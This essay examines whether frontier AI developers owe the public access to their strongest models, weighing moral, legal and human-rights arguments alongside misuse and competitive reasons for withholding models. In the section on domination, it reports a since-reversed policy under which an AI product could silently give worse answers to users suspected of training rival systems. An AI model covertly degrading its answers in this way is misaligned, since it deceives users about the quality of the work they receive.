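# Whether frontier AI companies owe the public their most capable models, and how public-benefit missions bear on commercial duties

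## What frontier capabilities are and what it would mean to owe them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and work through mathematics, so people in almost any trade may have some use for it. A handful of companies build frontier models, and each decides who may use them, when, at what price and for how long. Ethics, corporate law and public policy all bear on whether, in making these decisions, the companies owe the public anything beyond what any firm owes its customers. The question is most pressing for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose stated purpose is to benefit humanity.

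Much of the dispute is about frontier capabilities, which only the newest and strongest models have. Hacking is the standard example. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, the company's Astra model can, with the right tools and access, find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Both a hospital's security staff and the people attacking the hospital would want that ability. Such a capability stays at the frontier only until cheaper or freely downloadable models catch up, so the claim that the public is owed it is partly a claim about when the public should get it.

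### From training to retirement

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. The developer then chooses what to do with it.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The research team | Everything |
| Internal deployment | The company's own staff and systems | Everything |
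| Restricted access | Organisations or people whom the developer or a government has approved | Approval, price, safeguards, availability |
| General release | Anyone who accepts the terms and pays | Price, usage limits, safeguards, availability |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Nothing, in copies already downloaded |
| Retirement | No outside user, unless the weights are public | Whether to bring it back |

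The developer's concerns change between research and release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sealed-off test environments for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against large-scale misuse once outsiders have the model. This protection relies largely on safeguards, the technical measures that make a released model refuse or redirect dangerous requests.

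Few models pass through every stage, and some occupy two at once. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is on general release, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. The Chinese company Moonshot took its Kimi K3.1 Pro from one stage to the next within a fortnight. Customers could use the model through a programming interface from 23 October, and Moonshot promised the full weights by 4 November (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Other models may never be released. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) allows for systems that a provider uses only in-house for their entire lifetime.

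Writers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Most mean a company's own use of a model that outsiders do not have. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can buy it. That definition suits the paper's purpose of safety oversight. The narrower definition is more useful for questions of access because it covers only models the public cannot use.

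### How far apart the internal, public and open models are

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in AI capabilities, and their order changes from month to month. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index. On 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of that index, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record.

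Those rankings cover models that outsiders can test. The companies have stronger ones, if only because they test and use a model before anyone else gets it. There is little public evidence of this. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosures that employees widely used Mythos Preview, the first of the Mythos models, during the later stages of its development, and that the company estimated their average productivity gain at a factor of four. But outsiders cannot reliably measure the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between the best model a company uses and the best one the public can use. Regulators have the same problem, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes as circular, since "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel."

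The gap between the models companies use internally and those they release may grow. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports researchers' predictions of what companies would do with models that can carry out AI research themselves. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small and the answers are guesses, and some interviewees pointed to the commercial pressure to sell. One described a middle course, in which a company never releases its large model but sells cheaper models distilled from it, meaning trained to imitate it. Customers would keep getting new products but couldn't tell how far these lagged behind the company's internal model.

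Open-weight models are easier to place relative to the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each leading open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These counts are less exact than they look, because a model's rank depends on the index used. Kimi equalled Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, which was built for comparisons over time. On the main index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Willison reported, Kimi had beaten Fable 5.1 and trailed only Opus 5.5. Other measurements still give roughly similar lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings, gives an average of four months for the first part of 2026. The lag is longer in hacking.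 Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that the leading open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, only matched the scores closed models had reached at least six months earlier.

If these lags hold, someone who waits until the middle of 2027 will be able to download a model close to the best one on sale today. That weakens the complaint of anyone denied access now, but doesn't eliminate it. Other companies would have to keep publishing weights, which none of them is obliged to do, and for some purposes the value of access lies in having it half a year early. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the lag in hacking ability as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to repair their systems before similar abilities spread without safeguards. Raschka measures the lag from the date a closed model goes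 on sale, so open models are even further behind companies' internal models, by an unknown amount.

The companies also differ in legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh alongside stockholders' returns. OpenAI's for-profit company has been a PBC since October 2025 and is controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are ordinary business corporations. Their directors may consider the public's interests, but their charters name no public benefit that would oblige them to. If a duty to share frontier models came only from the PBC form, Google would not have it, however good its models were.

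### Five things a company might owe

"Access to AI" runs together several claims that need separate arguments.

The most demanding version of the duty would require a company to give the public access to any model its own staff can use, either at once or after a short delay. A company could sell an excellent product and still fail this duty by keeping a better model to itself for longer than that.

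Access on fair terms concerns the models a company does offer. The terms include price, usage limits and the rules about who gets approval for a restricted model. Anthropic charges $8 for every million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends to Fable 5.2 and $40 for every million it returns, while Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 and $10. Safeguards matter too, because a vaccine researcher has little practical access to a model that keeps refusing legitimate questions. People who agree that terms should be fair may still disagree about whether fairness means one price for everybody or a lower one for those who could not otherwise pay.

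Continued availability matters once people have built something on a model. Retiring the model can break a firm's software or leave a scientist unable to repeat an experiment, even when the replacement is better on every test.

Owing the public a share of the benefits is different from owing it access, because a company could share what the technology yields without letting anyone else use the model. It might pay money into a public fund, or use the model to develop a drug and license the drug at a low price.

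The public could also be owed information about which models exist. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on their internal models under four headings: capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. The reports would include how the internal models differ from the public ones, what share of the company's in-house computing they use, and how long they run without a person steering them. To protect trade secrets and security, the public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted third parties would get the sensitive details. California's SB 53 already requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, it does not specify what the public should learn about internal deployments. This information matters to all the other claims, since people cannot ask for a stronger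 model if they do not know it exists. It also matters because, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, what a company does with its internal systems today determines which products outsiders get later, and when.

An invented case shows how a company can provide some of these without the others. A company whose profits go to its shareholders finishes training a model, Larch 4, in January, and its researchers start using it. In March the company publishes a full account of what Larch 4 can do. In June it puts the model on general release at a single low price, with a discount for schools. By then its researchers have moved on to Larch 5, which is much better at finding software flaws. The company publishes Larch 5's test results but says it has no plans to sell the model. The following spring it retires Larch 4 with thirty days' notice, and a clinic that had spent four months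 checking its appointment software against Larch 4 has to start again.

This company has done well on information, and most people would call its terms fair. It has not released its best model, and it did not give the clinic continued availability. People could disagree about whether it shared the benefits. Its defenders would say that every customer who paid $40 for work worth $400 kept most of the gain. A critic would reply that this gain went only to people who had $40 and a use for the work.

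The verdicts can change independently when the facts change. If the company had published Larch 4's weights, the clinic could have kept its software running, because a developer cannot retire weights that thousands of people have copied, but access to Larch 5 would not have changed. If the company had released neither model but had used Larch 5 to design a malaria drug and given the patent away, it would have shared a large benefit with people who may never use an AI model, without giving anyone access to either model.

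### Kinds of duty

Someone who says that the company should have released Larch 5 may mean that release would have done good, that the company owed it, or that someone could have forced the company to release it. Giving every school in the world free use of Larch 4 might do a great deal of good without anyone being entitled to it. The clinic may have been morally owed more than thirty days' notice even if its contract required only thirty. A legal duty comes from a statute, a contract or a company's charter, and a court can enforce it if someone with the right to sue asks. A moral duty can exist whether or not a court would enforce it, and many never come before one.

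An agent owes a directed duty to a particular person or group, who is wronged if the agent does not perform it. Someone who borrows a bicycle, for instance, owes it to the owner to return it, and the owner can demand it back or let the borrower keep it. In 1913, the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld described the legal version, pairing each such duty with a claim held by someone else. Undirected duties have no matching claim. Many people think, for example, that the owner of a great painting ought not to burn it, though it is hard to name anyone the burning would wrong.

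The phrase "owed to the public" leaves unclear who has a claim, if anyone does. If each member of the public has a claim to a frontier model, then a programmer in Lagos whom the company turns away has a complaint of her own, and the company must answer to her. The claim might instead belong to the public as a body, and a government could press or waive it. Or the company may have only a general duty to use a powerful technology well, which it owes to no one in particular. The programmer could then think the company had behaved badly, as anyone could, but it would not have wronged her individually.

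Philosophers since Kant have also distinguished perfect duties from imperfect ones. A perfect duty requires a specific act, such as repaying a loan, or forbids one, such as lying. An imperfect duty requires promoting some good but lets the agent choose when, how and for whom. Charity is the usual example. Nobody has to give to every cause, but a rich person who never gives to any has failed in the duty. If sharing the benefits of AI is an imperfect duty, a company may choose to support medicine rather than schools, or to act this year rather than next. Its critics would have trouble showing from a single decision that it had failed, and would have to look at its record over several years. A duty to release every model within six months of finishing it would be perfect, and anyone could check compliance by comparing the dates.

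Promises create duties. Moonshot probably owed nobody the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro at the start of October. Once it had named 4 November as the release date, developers could plan around it, and they would have had grounds for complaint if the weights had not come out by the end of that day. By Raschka's account, they came out on time. A duty created by a promise is directed, meaning that it is owed to the person who received the promise, who can waive it. It is as definite as the promise's wording. It can be hard to tell whether a corporate announcement is a promise or a description of current plans. That depends on what the company led people to expect and whether it meant them to rely on it. Courts are stricter, and American judges do not usually enforce a promise made for nothing in return, although someone who reasonably relied on one and suffered a loss as a result can sometimes recover.

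## Moral arguments that the public is owed access

A company that has promised the public nothing may still owe it access to frontier models on other grounds. Five possible grounds are the public's contribution to the models, the good that access could do, the power that sole control gives a company, people's need for AI in their work, and the human right to share in scientific progress. These grounds lead to different duties, and some are better arguments for payment or outside oversight than for access.

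### The public's contribution

Companies make models largely out of material that other people produced. The argument from contribution runs as follows:

1. Companies train frontier models on the writing of many millions of people, using methods that grew out of openly published research.
2. They neither paid most of these people nor asked them.
3. Whoever makes a valuable product from other people's work, without paying or asking them, owes them something in return.
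4. So the companies owe the public something in return.

In a July 2026 post, *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, complains that universities produced many of AI's founding breakthroughs but now have little access to the systems that companies built on them. He adds that even the training data exist because the internet's designers kept its basic protocols open.

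One objection is that everyone builds on published work. A chemist who learned her trade from library books does not owe their authors her inventions. Scientists who publish openly generally expect others, including companies, to use their results. Copying a text also takes nothing from its writer.

But the chemist does not put the people who wrote her textbooks out of work. A translator may find that the translations she posted online in 2005 helped train the model that now does her job, and she could not have agreed to a use that nobody had thought of. This reply is a good one, though it supports paying the translator more than it supports giving her access, since a subscription to the model would not replace her lost income. Access is a more fitting return for researchers, who need the best models to continue the kind of work that made those models possible. Even so, Konwinski proposes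 a research commons, paid for by governments, philanthropists and willing companies, that would give independent scientists large amounts of computing power and state-of-the-art models. He does not ask companies to release everything they have.

It is also unclear who counts as "the public". People who wrote a great deal online, much of it in English, contributed far more than a herder in Chad who has never used the internet. If the return should match the contribution, the herder gets almost nothing, which is an odd result for an argument about what companies owe humanity. A defender can answer that the contribution was collective, like the making of a language, and that everyone should share equally in the return. The company would then owe a share of the benefits rather than access.

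### The good that access could do

In November 1971, when nine million refugees from East Bengal lacked food and shelter, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer 1972) about what people in rich countries ought to do to help. He defends two versions of a principle. On the stronger version, anyone who can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. The weaker version covers only very bad things that the helper can prevent without sacrificing anything morally significant. Singer thinks the weaker version is enough for his purposes, and gives the example of a passer-by who ought to wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, although it will muddy his clothes. Singer thinks the duty to help is the same whether the child is ten yards or ten thousand miles away, and whether or not other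 people are standing around the pond doing nothing.

Applied to a frontier developer, the weaker principle gives this argument:

1. Whoever can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant ought to do so.
2. Access to a frontier model would prevent some very bad things, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital.
3. The developer could provide that access without sacrificing anything morally significant.
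4. So the developer ought to provide it.

The third premise is the weak point. Someone has to pay for the computing power behind every answer a model gives, and wide release may help the hospital's attackers as much as the hospital. Most uses of a model, such as writing marketing emails, also don't prevent serious harm, so declining to give them away is not comparable to leaving a child to drown in a pond.

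A defender of the argument can give up the general claim and keep the particular ones. For example, the company could offer the model free to hospitals, where the possible loss is great and the extra cost small. People will still dispute what counts as a morally significant sacrifice. *Peter Singer Famine Affluence and Morality*, a study guide to Singer's essay, puts designer clothes at one extreme and a good life for one's own child at the other, and treats the cases in between as unclear. A company's revenue lies in between, because some of it pays for luxuries and some pays for safety research.

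Critics have long complained that Singer's principle is too demanding. Applied repeatedly, it might require a company to give away computing power until it could not afford to train another model. Singer accepts that the principle is demanding but denies that this counts against it, because how people ordinarily judge does not settle how they ought to judge. He does allow that people who exhaust themselves helping will help less in the end, and a company could make the same argument about its finances. He also allows that what others have given, or can be expected to give, affects how much remains to be done. If a free model will protect the hospital equally well in three months, the developer can prevent only the attacks that occur before then, though this would still matter greatly to a hospital attacked in the second month.

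Singer argues that giving to famine relief is a duty, not charity, and that failing to give is wrong. Many people would call it charity when a company shares its models, and would praise the company for sharing them but not blame it for withholding them. Singer does not say that the refugees hold a claim against each particular giver, although he quotes Thomas Aquinas, who went further and held that a rich man's surplus "is owed, of natural right, to the poor for their sustenance." Singer's own argument can therefore show that a company acts wrongly in withholding a model, but not that it wrongs any one person it turns away.

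### Power over people who need the model

A slave whose kindly master never interferes with him is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment. The philosopher Philip Pettit built a theory of freedom around cases like this. He defines domination as the extent to which one party can interfere in another's choices at will and with impunity. Hamilton (2025) applies this definition to technology companies in *Digital Domination*. Freedom in this sense requires both open doors and "no doorkeeper who can close a door" with little or no penalty.

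1. One party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity.
2. A company with sole control of a capability that people need can shut them out, raise the price or weaken the product, and nobody can make it answer for doing so.
3. Domination is wrong even when the dominant party behaves well.
4. So the company ought not to keep such control.

Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Researchers objected and the company reversed it. Konwinski was less troubled by the policy than by Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make. Howard (2023) had raised a broader worry three years earlier in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, arguing that whoever holds the full model has far more power than people who can reach it only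 through a restricted service, partly because the holder can study it, alter it and use it to build the next one.

Pettit's own account supplies a good objection. He counts something as unjust interference only if it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's options. A company that builds a new model and keeps it in-house leaves everyone else's options as they were. And where several companies sell comparable models, a customer mistreated by one can switch to another, so that company does not act with impunity.

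The objection succeeds against claims from people who want a model they have never had. It is less convincing for people who already rely on one, because withdrawing or weakening a model they have built their work around does make their options worse. They also cannot leave in protest at a change they do not know about. Competition protects them less if the leading companies all adopt the same restrictions.

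If the problem is domination, an ordinary subscription does not solve it, because a subscriber is more exposed to the company's power than someone who never opened an account. She needs a check on that power, such as an independent appeal, a regulator or a good alternative supplier. Hamilton therefore asks for ways to hold developers accountable. Open weights would go further, since a company cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

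Brooks (2025) favours that remedy in *Frontier AI Should Be Open-Source* (also titled *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*). Ben Brooks is a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and used to run public policy for Stability AI, the company behind the open image model Stable Diffusion. He describes OpenAI and Meta as converging on the same approach, in which models behind the frontier are open and those at the frontier are closed. He warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies must automate their work with tools rented from a handful of firms. Brooks argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't address. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) instead puts the burden of proof on the developer, and would make openness depend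 on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

Brooks wants regulators to allow and encourage companies to publish frontier weights, which is weaker than saying that companies have a duty to release them. He concedes that the cost of training may leave few firms willing to publish weights for long. His claim about monopoly is conditional on frontier capability becoming indispensable.

### Needing AI to earn a living

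Konwinski thinks that AI is becoming indispensable, and compares it with railways, electricity and the internet. These technologies changed who could take part in the economy and who could not. In most countries a firm that supplies electricity may not pick its customers or double one household's bill out of dislike. Many people think such conduct would be wrong even if no law forbade it, and the argument from dependence extends that judgement to AI:

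1. People need certain goods to take part in economic life, electricity among them.
2. Whoever supplies such a good ought to serve everybody on fair terms and ought not to cut anyone off without good reason.
3. Frontier models are becoming such a good.
4. So their developers will owe everybody service on fair terms.

An objector can accept nearly all of this and still deny that people who depend on AI need frontier models. A household that needs electricity doesn't need it to come from the newest power station. Someone who writes business letters or keeps a shop's accounts may need a competent model, but last year's is good enough and costs very little.

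For some work, however, the capability a person needs depends on what other people have. A freelance programmer who bids against competitors with a better model has to match their speed and price. A bank's security staff need tools about as good as the attackers'. In these cases, last year's model may be worth little, even if it seemed good at the time.

This reply saves the argument but narrows its conclusion. The programmer needs parity with her competitors, and a company could give her that by selling the new model to everyone or to no one. A duty to keep competition fair therefore doesn't by itself require release, but it does forbid a company to supply some competitors and refuse others without a good reason. Where the duty does require service, the company may charge for it, as utilities do, but the price must be fair. The service must also continue, which matters more to someone who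 has built a business around a model than to someone who is just curious about it.

### The right to share in scientific progress

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) recognises everyone's right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits." Porsdam and Porsdam Mann, in *The Right to Science*, set beside it Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a treaty of 1966, with its right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications." Neither text mentions AI. The argument from them is nevertheless short:

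1. Everyone has a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications.
2. Frontier models are applications of scientific progress.
3. People cannot enjoy the benefits of an application to which they have no access.
4. So everyone has a right of access to frontier models.

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights gives the fullest official reading of the right in *General comment No. 25* (2020), which guides governments but does not bind them. The comment supports the argument in some respects. The committee wants everyone to have equal access to the applications of science, particularly those people need to enjoy other rights. It also says the right covers the quality of the science, defined as the most advanced and up-to-date science that is generally accepted and verifiable. An old but adequate model might not meet that standard.

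But the Covenant binds states, not companies. The United States, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are based, signed the Covenant but has never ratified it. The third premise is doubtful too. People benefit from a particle accelerator without having access to it, and they could benefit from a drug designed by a model without using the model.

A supporter can reply that governments have to regulate companies to meet their own obligations. The committee says states should stop private bodies from interfering with the right and legally require companies, especially big technology companies, to check their effects on human rights. It also says states should prevent unreasonably high prices for essential medicines, seeds and schoolbooks from undermining people's rights, and use compulsory licences for medicines where necessary. Under a compulsory licence, a government lets other firms make a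 patented product and the patent holder receives payment.

The right to science gives people a claim against their governments, and gives companies duties mostly through what governments require of them. It also allows inventors to earn income from their work. An early draft, dated 31 December 1945 and reproduced in *Codifying the human right to science* (Schabas, 2023), let everyone share in the benefits of science on terms that gave inventors a "fair return", and required states not to let patents create monopolies that shut people out. The committee's minimum obligation requires states to ensure access only to those applications that are critical to health and other economic, social and cultural rights. A model that diagnosed tuberculosis in places without doctors might well qualify, but one that wrote better advertisements would not.

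The committee accepts limits on the right if they have a basis in law, serve the general welfare and burden people no more than necessary. It endorses precaution where an application of science may cause unacceptable harm, but it wants the public to know the risks and help decide whether they are acceptable.

### Nozick's medical researcher

All five arguments assume that a company may owe people something it never agreed to give them and never took from them. The American philosopher Robert Nozick denied this, using an example that closely resembles the AI case. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagines a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. In Nozick's view, the researcher does the sick no wrong, even if they desperately need the drug, because he has taken nothing from them. Everyone else can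 get the same chemicals, and without his work the drug would not exist. The same is true of the only surgeon able to perform a certain operation. She eats food to stay alive, but food is plentiful, so eating it does not mean she owes her patients anything.

The example rests on a condition about property that Nozick took from John Locke. Locke thought a person could come to own something unowned by working on it, provided there was "enough and as good left in common for others." Nozick reads this condition, the Lockean proviso, as meaning that a person cannot gain full ownership of an unowned thing if taking it leaves those who can no longer use it worse off, unless he compensates them. Nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes. If a man owns one of several water holes and the others dry up, the same limit then applies to him, even though the drought was not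 his fault.

The proviso rests on a view about persons. In his critical study *Nozick on Appropriation*, the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen reads Nozick as starting from self-ownership, the view that each person may use his own powers as he wishes so long as he does not use them aggressively against others. If the sick had a claim to the drug, they would have a claim to the researcher's labour, and Nozick thinks nobody has such a claim without the researcher's consent.

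A frontier developer can compare itself to Nozick's researcher. It hires willing engineers and buys chips at the market price, and anyone who lacks its model is no worse off than if the company had never existed. The comparison is weakest for training text, because the researcher bought his chemicals, while developers did not buy much of the writing they used. If that use violated the writers' rights, the developer's title to the model is flawed by Nozick's own standards, and a follower of Nozick has to take the argument from contribution seriously. If the use was legitimate, the comparison holds, since the writers still have their texts.

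### When other people's use makes the excluded worse off

People without access to a frontier model may be worse off because others have it, unlike the patients in Nozick's example, who are not made sicker when someone else gets the drug. His proviso against leaving others worse off may therefore not protect the developer.

If the programmer in Lagos loses her clients to competitors who have the model, she is poorer than she was before it existed. Nozick's proviso does not help her, because he expressly excludes the harm sellers do to each other by competing. Showing that her loss was large would not help either. Nozick compares people's situation with what it would be in a world without private property, which he considers so unproductive that only a catastrophe would leave anyone worse off than that.

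A hospital might have a stronger case. Suppose that a developer sells a model widely, criminals use it, and ordinary security software no longer keeps them out. Only the developer's newer, unreleased model can protect the hospital's systems. The hospital has lost the reliable computers it used to have, not just a competition, much as travellers lose their water when the other holes dry up. In a footnote, Nozick makes an exception for an owner whose water hole survived because he took special precautions. The developer could claim that exception because it built the newer model at its own expense. But the claim is much less persuasive if the developer's own sales caused the hospital's loss, because Nozick forbids an owner to use his property, alone or together with others, in a way that pushes people below the baseline.

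Even then, the developer may not have violated the proviso, because the baseline is low. A hospital that has gone back to paper records is still better off than anyone would be in a world without property. The proviso would clearly apply only if the damage were far worse, for instance if power and water failed across a country. The developer could then meet its duty by compensating the victims, for example by protecting them with the newer model. Short of that, under Nozick's theory, the criminals do wrong as aggressors, and perhaps a seller who knowingly supplied them does too, but a developer who merely kept its better model private does not.

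Nozick's remarks on patents place another limit on the developer. He thinks a patent is fair only for about as long as others would have taken to make the invention without knowing of it, and that anyone who does invent the thing independently should be free to use and sell it. In AI that period is short, since open models trail closed ones by only a few months. A developer that keeps its model secret complies with this limit if rivals are free to build their own. It would breach the limit if it got a law passed that stopped them from using what they had built.

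On the whole, the proviso protects the developer even when the people the developer excludes end up worse off. Those who find this unacceptable have to reject the baseline. They can ask why the programmer's position should be compared with a world without property rather than one in which the public jointly owned its accumulated knowledge and charged companies to use it. Nozick would answer that the public never jointly owned that knowledge. Much of the disagreement about AI companies' duties depends on whether he is right.

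### Friedman and the managers

Nozick's argument concerns what owners may do with their property, while the economist Milton Friedman's concerns the managers they employ. Friedman (1970), in *The Social Responsibility Of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*, argues that an executive is the owners' agent and should run the business as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. An executive who gives up profit for some social purpose is spending other people's money. In effect he taxes the stockholders and decides how to use the proceeds, though no voter chose him to do either. Nor does being good at running a company qualify him to judge which social purposes deserve the money.

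If an executive at Google gave the world free use of its best model, Friedman would say that she had taxed the stockholders to pay for it. This is a serious objection to the argument from beneficence, which would have managers spend money on strangers. It has much less force against an argument that the company owes a debt. A manager who pays a supplier's invoice is not taxing the stockholders, because the money was never theirs to keep. If the company owes the translator something for her work, paying her is like paying the invoice. Friedman's view is about managers' duties to the owners, and it leaves open what the owners themselves may owe.

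He makes an exception, which matters for AI, for corporations whose owners set them up for a purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital or a school. Their managers should pursue that purpose. Investors in a company that announces a public mission can hardly call it a tax when its managers carry out that mission, although they may dispute what it requires.

Friedman's point about democracy can also count against the companies. He thought that people who perform the functions of government should gain office through a political process. An executive who decides which hospitals and countries may have a powerful capability is doing something close to governing. Friedman and Konwinski both object to private executives making public decisions based on their own good intentions.

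### A company with a cure

Suppose a company discovers a drug that cures a fatal lung disease. A course of treatment costs $50 to make, and the company charges $90,000. Its chemists started from published university research and from tissue that patients donated. A million people have the disease, most cannot pay, and there is no other treatment.

| Argument | What it yields | Who could demand it |
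|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Payment, or a share of the benefits | Tissue donors, and the taxpayers who funded the research |
| Beneficence | Access for patients who cannot pay | Perhaps nobody, though withholding it is wrong |
| Power | Access that the company cannot end at will | Every patient |
| Dependence | Access at a fair price, and a steady supply | Every patient |
| Right to science | Access secured by the government, with payment to the company | Every patient, from the government |

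Singer's argument is strongest here because the drug costs little to make, the loss it prevents is enormous, and patients who can afford the full price can go on paying it. Someone who keeps the usual line between duty and charity will say that the company has a very strong reason to help, but not a duty. Nozick could say the same. He denies that the patients have a claim, but he could still think badly of a company that lets them die.

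The other arguments give odder results. The company could pay the tissue donors what it owes them and still let everybody else die. If it gave the drug free to every patient but remained free to stop, it would satisfy Singer but not Pettit, who would want a second manufacturer or a court to which patients could appeal. The argument from dependence fits awkwardly because it is about taking part in economic life, and these patients have a more urgent problem. Still, if a company must serve everyone on fair terms when people need its product to work, that duty applies with even more force when they need it to live.

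### How a frontier model differs from the cure

Everyone who needs a particular drug needs it to treat the same disease, but a frontier model has thousands of uses, few of which save lives. The arguments from beneficence and human rights therefore make a strong case for giving access to particular users, such as hospitals and clinics without doctors, but a weak case for most of the public.

A $50 course of treatment is also a one-time expense, whereas a model uses computing power every time somebody asks it a question, and computing power used for one user is not available to another. A company that gave everyone free access would have to keep paying for it permanently, unless it published the weights and left users to pay for their own computing.

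A drug company can share a drug's benefits only by getting it to patients, whereas an AI developer can share a model's benefits without sharing the model. This weakens the case for access to the model itself, although people who receive only results have no say in which problems the developer works on.

A drug patent normally lasts twenty years, and most of the million patients would be dead before it expired. Open models, however, catch up with a frontier model in months, so the people who lose a great deal by waiting are mainly those with an opponent, such as a bank under attack or a firm whose competitors already have the model.

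Other differences make the AI company's position harder to defend. One patient's recovery doesn't harm the patients still waiting, but one firm can use a model to take another firm's customers. The drug company gains nothing by using the cure itself, while an AI company can use its best model internally to build a better one and to sell services that compete with the customers it refused. The argument from power is therefore stronger for AI than for the cure, and it grows stronger as the gap between the company's internal and public models widens.

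Finally, criminals can use a frontier model to hurt people who don't have it, which nobody can do with the lung drug. A company that withholds the model may therefore be protecting the people who ask for it.

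## Reasons to withhold a model, and the cost of withholding it

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants to put AI in as many hands as possible, but in a post quoted in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, he wrote that releasing models might empower malicious actors, disrupt society and the economy, and accelerate an unsafe race between developers. He wrote that OpenAI would change its plans significantly if these harms came to outweigh the benefits. Most arguments for withholding a model concern either malicious actors or the race between developers.

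### Misuse, and time for defenders

Most customers mean no harm, but a few can do great damage with a model. Many hospitals run the same software, so a gang that used a model to find one flaw in it could attack hundreds of them in a week. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore has to consider the worst that a few people could do with it, as well as what most people will do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 bars the release of a model that reaches a level of dangerous capability the company calls High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. Safeguards are the usual way to do that, but they suit some dangers better than others. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a July 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argues that an engineered disease is probably harder to defend against than a cyberattack, but that a model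 can refuse dangerous questions about biology without hindering defenders. In computer security, an engineer has to find a flaw before she can fix it, so she asks the same questions as an attacker, and a safeguard strict enough to stop criminals would also stop her.

Where safeguards don't work well, delaying a model's public release can give defenders a head start, but only if the company gives them the model early, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in 2026. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, says that as models get better at hacking, people need to use them quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. The head start ends when attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere, and a company can't control when its rivals release one.

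### Faster research by rivals

Release also helps other companies build AI. Rivals can use the new model to write code and run experiments in their own research. They can also copy it by distillation, in which they send the model a very large number of questions and train their own models to answer in the same way. Distillation requires an account but not the weights. *Beware delaying public deployment* treats research acceleration as plausibly the biggest drawback of release, because it brings more powerful AI sooner and shrinks the leading developer's lead.

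The usual reason given for the public to care about one company's lead is that a developer will be less afraid to stop and fix a dangerous model if it is a year ahead of its rivals than if it is a month ahead. This assumes that the leader is more careful than its rivals and would use its lead to improve safety. The leader is badly placed to judge either assumption, especially since withholding the model also protects its business.

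A company might instead release the model but block its use for advanced AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do. The block would need to be disclosed to users, unlike the silent one that Konwinski criticised.

### GPT-2 and the origin of iterative deployment

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version and released only a much smaller one with a technical paper. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses it feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam, phishing and fake social media posts. The company called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

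Howard (2019) reports in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who worked on language processing reacted mostly negatively to the decision, and that some thought OpenAI only wanted publicity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took no side on the decision but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

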